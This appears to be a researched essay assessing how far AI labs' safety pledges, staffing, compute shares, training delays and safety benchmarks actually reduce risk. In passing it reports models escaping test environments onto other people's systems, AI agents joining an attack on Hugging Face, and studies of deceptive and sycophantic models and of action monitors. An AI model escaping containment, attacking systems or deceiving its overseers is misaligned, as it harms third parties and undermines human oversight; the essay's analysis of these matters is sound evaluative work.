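In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company hoped to solve the problem within four years, and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute, or computing power, comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. These are scarce and expensive, and researchers need them for large experiments, so this was a serious offer. According to AIwire's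 *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that 20 per cent "is not a small amount". He also said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so part of the new effort was existing work under another name.

Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Six people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). When the team asked for extra GPUs between quarterly budget meetings, executives routinely refused. The team still did some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas.

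The six spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their shares in OpenAI, and the company didn't respond to Fortune's questions. But Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed mainly about the timing of the shortage, which affects how we explain it. Most said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman then returned. One said the team had been short of chips from the start.

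It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because 20 per cent of the compute "secured to date" is a fixed amount, though it can easily be misread as a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever use. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge was then for 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years. Those 5 units would be a tenth of the total if the company used 50 units in the first year, but only a hundredth if it used 500 in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

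On the last of these readings, OpenAI could still keep its pledge, because the four years run until July 2027. But it disbanded the team in the first year, which it would hardly have done if it had meant to give the team most of the promised chips in the final year. Other teams would have to use them instead. When American senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had always intended the 20 per cent for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment.

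The original announcement gives this reading some support. OpenAI promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But that problem, how to control systems smarter than people, is much narrower than "AI safety", which could include training ChatGPT not to insult its users. OpenAI would have to do that anyway to sell the product. The more of this ordinary work OpenAI counts toward the 20 per cent, the less the pledge adds to what it would have done without one.

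Keeping the pledge would also earn OpenAI less moral credit than a gift of the same size. If its public promise was binding, delivering the computing power only fulfils an obligation, as when Barry and Cullity's boater removes toxin that the townspeople have paid him to remove. OpenAI could also use the pledge to recruit researchers from July 2023, before it had delivered anything, whereas Swaggi waited until he had done the favour.

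### 373 people on a payroll of 11,000

The labs don't publish how many staff or chips they devote to safety. In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI how many of their staff worked on safety. When they wouldn't say, the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent, according to the column as published in Mint.

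Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for anyone whose work seemed to involve making AI safe. It counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even people taking part in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. But it would have missed employees who say little about their jobs online.

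OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people at the company work on reducing risk. xAI didn't reply.

Anthropic has a point, because an engineer may spend the morning improving a model's coding and the afternoon teaching it not to write viruses, and job titles don't show the split. But the labs could use their payroll records to publish a count of safety staff under whatever definition they think is fair. Even if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true share would still be under 7 per cent.

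A small team can also achieve a lot. The columnist notes that a core group of roughly a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the 84 pages of moral guidelines that Anthropic gives its Claude models. The columnist takes these as signs of how little the companies invest in work that brings them so much praise, but they are equally good evidence that head count is a poor measure of results.

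### Six per cent of one week in July

Anthropic has since disclosed more about how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power that went into AI research during a sample week in July. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI itself carried out.

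Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But the two figures aren't the ends of an estimate. Safety work used 6 per cent of the computing power for all AI research and 12 per cent of the computing power for one kind of it. Safety work also includes much more than monitoring, and both percentages leave out the large amount of computing power that Anthropic uses to answer its customers.

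The 6 per cent may well be too low as a measure of effort. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. However, Anthropic did the classifying itself, and the figure covers a single week, so it can't show a trend. The company plans to publish such measures regularly, which should make trends easier to see.

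Some other figures in the same release come closer to measuring results. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A monitoring system screened every action before the agent could take it. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Anthropic could find out which by having some agents misbehave on purpose and counting how many the monitor catches. The public would learn more from that number than from the share of chips.

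### When the budget triples

Even if a lab could prove that it had doubled the share of its budget spent on safety, the public wouldn't know whether the danger had fallen. In the following invented example, the lab's budget grows from 100 to 300 while the safety share rises from 5 to 10 per cent, and the rest goes to capabilities work.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 300 | +200 |
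| Safety share | 5% | 10% | doubled |
| Safety spending | 5 | 30 | +25 |
| Capabilities spending | 95 | 270 | +175 |

The lab can truthfully announce that it spends six times as much on safety as before, even though it added seven units of capabilities spending for every extra unit of safety spending.

Who is right about the danger depends on how much each kind of spending does. Suppose that each unit of capabilities spending adds one unit of risk, and each unit of safety spending removes *k* units. The risk before is 95 − 5*k*, and the risk after is 270 − 30*k*. The second is smaller only if

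25*k* > 175, or *k* > 7.

So the public is safer only if a unit of safety spending removes more than seven times as much risk as a unit of capabilities spending adds. This is possible because one good safeguard can protect against every misuse of a certain kind. If the danger depended on the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending instead of the difference, the lab would look much better, because the ratio fell from 19:1 to 9:1. But nobody has measured *k* or shown which formula is closer to the truth, and we can't work out either from the budget.

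Anthropic's real budget has grown even faster than the one in the example. Its prospectus implies that training, research and internal use of its models cost at least $1.20 billion in computing power in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the July week was typical, safety research accounted for 6 per cent of the later sum, or about $360 million, which is a lot of money, and everything else came to about $5.6 billion. Even if Anthropic had spent nothing on safety a year earlier, its computing bill for everything else would have more than quadrupled. Some of that is office use of Claude rather than capabilities work, but Anthropic doesn't publish a finer breakdown.

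For this reason, some researchers would rather limit capabilities work than set a target for safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log every computing job, sort them into capabilities work and everything else, publish the totals about every two weeks and let an outside auditor check them. In their illustration, a lab that agrees to slow down cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power and uses much of the difference to serve customers. Although serving customers isn't safety work, this shift could do more to delay dangerous models than doubling a small safety budget would.

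But a limit on the share has the same weakness as a target. If a lab's total computing power grows by a factor of more than 3.3, 20 per cent of the new total is more than 66 per cent of the old one. Anthropic's total computing bill grew by a factor of 3.8 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. At that rate, a lab could make the cut that Dean and Larsen illustrate and still spend more on capabilities than the year before.

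Sorting the jobs is also difficult. Dean and Larsen would count any job that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's. They worry that labs would mislabel jobs or run them on computers outside the audited system, but they think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66 to 20. But if they mean 6 per cent of all computing power, the error could be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported.

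Budgets are only an indirect measure of what matters, which is whether safety keeps up with capability. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures aimed at this, such as whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates.

### Six weeks, a hundred people and fourteen days

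On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced measures that went beyond spending. It postponed pre-training, the first stage of training its next frontier model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, the Associated Press reports. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

Mathur gives the fullest account of the measures in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, to make the models' files harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

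That last number is impressive, but as with the blocked actions, we don't know the total. Anthropic has fixed nearly all the flaws in its systems if there were 20,000, but most remain if there were 100,000. An attacker may need only one, so the important facts are which flaws are left and how serious they are. Amodei said the number was representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry, which suggests that the flaws are common but doesn't show how many remain.

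Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September, so the 100 people reassigned were just under 2 per cent of its staff. But they were almost as many as the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found there in March. If that estimate was roughly right, the reassignment increased the safety staff very substantially.

Moving staff to safety research also takes them away from capabilities work, whereas hiring new safety researchers leaves that work unchanged. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models. The loss to capabilities work will last only as long as Anthropic leaves the old posts empty, and with $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, it can afford to refill them.

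The third measure is Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei called the wait an experiment that the company might extend, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

Still, Anthropic took these steps without waiting for its rivals. A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted its prospectus to mean that the company would let outside evaluators in but would not slow down alone. The November measures are some evidence against that reading, but a six-week delay is short, so he may still be mostly right.

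### Who can check the calendar?

Anthropic had already told investors, in its prospectus of 26 October, that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its models and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

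This is very probably the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, since the length, the stage of training and the concern about theft all match. It should therefore count only once in a tally of Anthropic's sacrifices. The stated purpose had broadened somewhat by November, when Amodei also mentioned alignment. Preventing theft protects the public, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. It also protects the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic would have had a reason to prevent theft even if it cared only about money.

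The blog Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify any of this, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead. The blogger accepts that something in the schedule really changed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but points out that the dates still come from the company. Customers saw no interruption. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

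The blogger makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides which research counts as capabilities work and which counts as exempt safety work, and it hasn't said that anyone will log which jobs use the new model or publish the log. An engineer could plausibly describe the same experiment as either kind. For example, if she tests whether a new model can find errors in another model's reasoning, she may learn both how to monitor models and how to make them reason better.

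These criticisms are fair, but outsiders could get the missing information. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. They could look up when pre-training began and which jobs used the new model in its first two weeks. METR has already done similar work, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff before estimating that the company's pace had roughly doubled in a year. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public still has to take some of the findings on trust, though it no longer has to rely on the company alone.

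OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have been easier to judge if the company had let an auditor check how much computing power it had secured, who was entitled to it and how much they had used so far. An audit would have been much better evidence than six anonymous sources and a letter to senators.

### Doing less of the dangerous thing

Safety spending and restraint are different, even when a company announces them together. Restraint means doing less of the risky activity or doing it later. A lab can spend more on safety without restraint, as the lab with the tripled budget did, or show restraint while spending less on safety.

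In the summer of 2026, after several of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations, NDTV reports. Those evaluations were safety work, since they measured how dangerous the models were. But a testing environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had spent between 10 and 34 hours on other people's systems. Suspending the tests reduced both Anthropic's safety work and an immediate danger, but a measure of safety spending would have recorded only the reduction in safety work.

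A delay in training counts as mitigation, because without it the public would face the same model sooner and perhaps with worse safeguards. How much it helps depends on what else happens in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe for every month it exists, until researchers find a reliable way to control it. The risk it adds is then

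monthly risk × months of exposure.

If the lab trains the model today and the solution is 20 months away, the model adds 2 points. If the lab waits a month and a half and the solution still arrives on the same date, people are exposed for 18.5 months and the model adds 1.85 points. Halving the monthly risk during the wait would cut the total to about 0.9. But if researchers need this model to find the solution, the solution will also arrive a month and a half late. People are then still exposed for 20 months, and the delay only postpones the danger unless the lab used the time to make the model safer. So the work Anthropic does before January may matter more than the delay itself.

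The effect of a delay also depends on which step a lab delays. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. A delay before release protects people from customers who would misuse the model. But the model already exists, so someone could steal it, or it could do damage from inside the company. Delaying training also prevents those dangers while the delay lasts. The 14-day wait provides neither kind of protection and only slows the model's successors.

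The six-week delay does not make Anthropic slower than it was a year ago. Only one training run has moved, but even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company working twice as fast as a year ago would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. Tech Trenches gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and even at 1.3, those 46 weeks would bring as much progress as about 60 weeks at the old pace. The delay reduces risk compared with not delaying, which is the comparison Amodei makes, but the company is still accelerating compared with last year.

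A company can also treat restraint as moral credit. Anthropic's delay makes the public safer while it lasts, and any improvements to its safeguards in that time will continue to do so afterward. A year from now, Anthropic could cite the six-week delay to excuse releasing a later model with weak safeguards, but the delay would do nothing to make that model safer.

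## Research measurements: safety work that also raises capability

When Anthropic reported how it divides its computing power, it counted research as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. It needed a rule for such cases because the same research can do both. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several examples. A tool that shows how a model reaches its answers might expose a deceptive model, but it could also help engineers design a better one. To test whether a model can do dangerous things by itself, researchers first have to help it do them as well as it can, and they may learn how to build more capable agents.

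Swaggi's favours and his stolen coats were separate entries in his ledger, but a safety paper that also raises capability is a single act that belongs in both columns. A lab can't fairly claim credit for the safety work without also counting the capability gain.

### How people's preferences train a chatbot

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model towards goals that are hard to write down as rules. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it to write fluently, but not to do what a user asks. Given a question, it may respond with more questions, as if continuing a list on a web page.

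With RLHF, people read pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88 per cent. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

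If people prefer polite answers and refusals to help with crimes, the chatbot learns to give them. Delaney and colleagues judge this training method reasonably effective at preventing offensive replies. Its main weakness is that people can reward only what they can judge, so an answer that looks right but is subtly wrong still gets a high score. This will happen more often as models come to know more than their raters.

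People also prefer helpful answers, so the same training makes a model much more useful. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and they could recall no consumer internet app that had grown faster. Nobody can divide the training neatly into a safety part and a sales part, because the people comparing answers often chose one that was both politer and more useful.

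### A few days or a few months

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients. He doesn't claim that all RLHF research is good, or that it automatically counts as progress on safety.

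Christiano accepts that the work sped up AI, but thinks the effect was small. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks developers could have made a chatbot nearly as good by training it to imitate well-written answers. He also thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

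One critic who replied to the post thought RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but the two came closer to agreement once the critic explained that he meant $10 billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. If RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, the critic's guess implies that it sped up the arrival of powerful AI by at least four to eight weeks, compared with Christiano's estimate of a few days.

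The critic saw Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users in early 2023, as what a company gets without RLHF, a product too erratic to sell. But this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the training badly. The critic is probably right that RLHF mattered commercially, since Delaney and colleagues also consider greater helpfulness its largest benefit to companies. That doesn't establish his estimate in weeks, which depends on how investors would have behaved without ChatGPT.

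Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good.

This is a fair reply, but the harm came sooner too. Christiano also concedes that starting safety work early achieved less than he had hoped. He had expected more ambitious methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else until larger models were available. He finds this the most compelling argument against his work's impact.

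### When a better model looks like a safer one

If one method can improve both safety and capability, a safety test may reward either. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this happened. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. They defined safetywashing as passing off research as safety work when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves other things.

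To give each model a single capabilities score, the researchers collected results for dozens of models on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination became its capabilities score. For chatbots, the combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across the twelve tests.

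They then calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark, or standard test, matched the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

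| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
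| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers used it to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do. MT-Bench is the closest to what RLHF trains for, and its scores correlated with capability more strongly than the capability tests correlated with one another on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly measured capability. A lab could improve its results on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then announce the improvement as progress on safety.

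Calibration shows how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, can be written for a model that is always *c* sure and right a share *p* of the time as

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. One that is 80 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time is less well calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.10 because it is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that kept only the first part.

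Ren and colleagues blame reputation as well as statistics. They say people often count work as safety research because a safety team did it, and that companies under public pressure and researchers applying for grants have reasons to use the label generously. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a set of questions about social groups as a safety measure, although the people who designed the questions had included them only for comparison and the results mostly tracked capability.

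However, a high correlation doesn't show that safety research on that topic is worthless. Newer cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, but fitting better brakes doesn't make a car faster. Similarly, a researcher can apply a safety method to a single model and check whether the model becomes safer without becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues recognise this but doubt that researchers will keep making that check once a benchmark becomes popular. They also conclude that theoretical work on alignment is a counterproductive guide to research, which goes well beyond what correlations between benchmarks can show.

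### Later tests of the tests

The original models are now old, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same problem with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other benchmarks on the same safety topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so a strong link doesn't always mean more capable models get better scores. One bias test, often the only one companies report when they release a model, behaved more like a reasoning test.

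The main exceptions were tests of whether a model refuses harmful or harmless requests, which seemed to measure something else, perhaps partly because of how they are graded. In these data, benchmarks that used another AI model to grade free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did, and a multiple-choice refusal test was grouped with other multiple-choice tests.

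The scoring rule can also change whether a single benchmark counts as measuring capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a test in which models read records of an AI agent's actions and judge whether it was unsafe. When they weighted the detection of unsafe and harmless records equally, scores had a 0.71 correlation with a standard knowledge test. When they counted only how many harmless records a model correctly passed, the correlation was 0.16. By Ren and colleagues' threshold, the same answers would count as capability under the first rule and as something distinct under the second. The benchmark's own headline score was worse still, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

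In their study, a sample of seven models suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation disappeared in a sample of 18. They also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. We would expect this if companies' choices about safety matter, though the data can't show what caused the differences.

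*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and models' inclination to behave safely. This does not contradict Ren and colleagues, who never claimed that every safety test tracks capability. *PropensityBench* measured capability with LMArena, a ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer. Ren and colleagues had included LMArena, under its earlier name Chatbot Arena, among the alignment benchmarks that they said mostly measured capability.

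Passing their check doesn't make a benchmark good. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused their data and found that many of the benchmarks that didn't track capability barely correlated with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests, so they don't form a single general measure of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 per cent of the benchmarks it reviewed relied on a single exchange with the model, which can't reveal much about an agent that works alone for hours.

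### What the labs choose to study

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 per cent, was about improving human feedback. Of the rest, 24 per cent of the papers were about how models work internally, 13 per cent about reliability in unfamiliar situations or under attack, and 11 per cent about tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies.

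Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each topic would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback methods that already work, such as RLHF, do all three. More speculative ones, such as debate, do much less, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that bring benefits quickly. Preventing models from seeking power could make them less useful, because a good business agent also needs to pursue goals persistently. Only three papers addressed power-seeking.

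Delaney and colleagues identified three topics that had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives. They found one paper on building small examples of deceptive models to test whether safety methods work on them, and two on designing systems that are safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. They found none on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, a gap that looks more serious after hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

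The count leaves out unpublished work, and labs have good reason not to publish some defences, since attackers would read them too. It also can't show why anyone wrote a paper. But if a method improves a product, somebody would probably have developed it even without concern for safety, so a lab deserves less credit for publishing it than for work on a neglected topic.

A newer count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), includes more companies and covers January 2020 to March 2025. It found that companies published 255 papers on safety and reliability, about 20 per cent of their papers on generative AI, while universities published 438, about 14 per cent of theirs. The corporate papers were concentrated in alignment and testing, with few on risks that appear after release. The two counts use different definitions, so comparing them wouldn't show whether any topic grew.

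### Models that do the safety research

More capable models can also make safety research faster, so the overlap between safety and capability is not always a reason to reduce the credit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each problem while largely preserving the model's general ability.

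The agents' best methods significantly reduced the problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't help.

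The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the humans couldn't refine their method after seeing the results. Still, weaker models could hardly have done this work, so the result gives some support to the argument that safety research needs frontier models. It doesn't show that using the models this way makes up for the danger of building them, since a lab can use the same agents to make the next model more capable.

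The result also concerns problems that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. A lab might then trust a dangerous model because the research looked convincing. Ren and colleagues' findings add to this worry, because an agent that works hard to improve a benchmark score will succeed whether or not the benchmark measures safety.

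### Four things to ask about a release

To decide how much credit a lab deserves for publishing a safety method, we need to know how much the method lowers risk at a given level of capability, how much it speeds up capability, whether rivals adopt it, and whether it would have appeared anyway. Let *s* be the yearly risk it would remove if every developer used it for safety, and *c* the yearly risk it would add if every developer used it to build more capable or more saleable models. Let *a* be the share of the field that uses it for safety, *b* the share that uses it for capability, and *t* the number of years before someone else would have published it. A rough estimate of the risk removed is then

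*t* × (*a* × *s* − *b* × *c*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that *s* is 0.4 percentage points a year, *c* is 0.3, and the method appears two years early. If everyone uses it to improve their products but only half the field uses it for safety, publishing adds 0.2 points of risk. If everyone also uses it for safety, publishing removes 0.2 points. If a rival would have published it a month later, the effect is less than a hundredth of a point either way. This also answers the dilemma put to Christiano. The less a release changes the timing, the less credit or blame it earns, but a large change isn't necessarily harmful.

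A lab can measure some of a safety method's effects before publishing by training the same model with and without it, then comparing the two on ordinary capability tests and on safety tests that don't merely track capability. Those comparisons would miss commercial effects like ChatGPT's, which depend on customers and investors. The lab can learn later whether rivals adopted the method, if they describe their training. It can only guess when the method would otherwise have appeared, though it helps to know whether other groups were close and whether they had a commercial reason to continue.

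RLHF spread widely because it made products better. This spread both its safety benefits and its commercial benefits, but the method's commercial value also made it likely that someone else would have developed it before long. Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons is nearly the opposite. It lowers a serious risk, adds little that most customers would pay for, and belongs to a category that included only two of the 80 papers. A lab that published a good way to do it would probably be well ahead of anyone else, but its rivals would have little commercial reason to use it. The lab could do more good by also making the method cheap to adopt and helping rivals install it.
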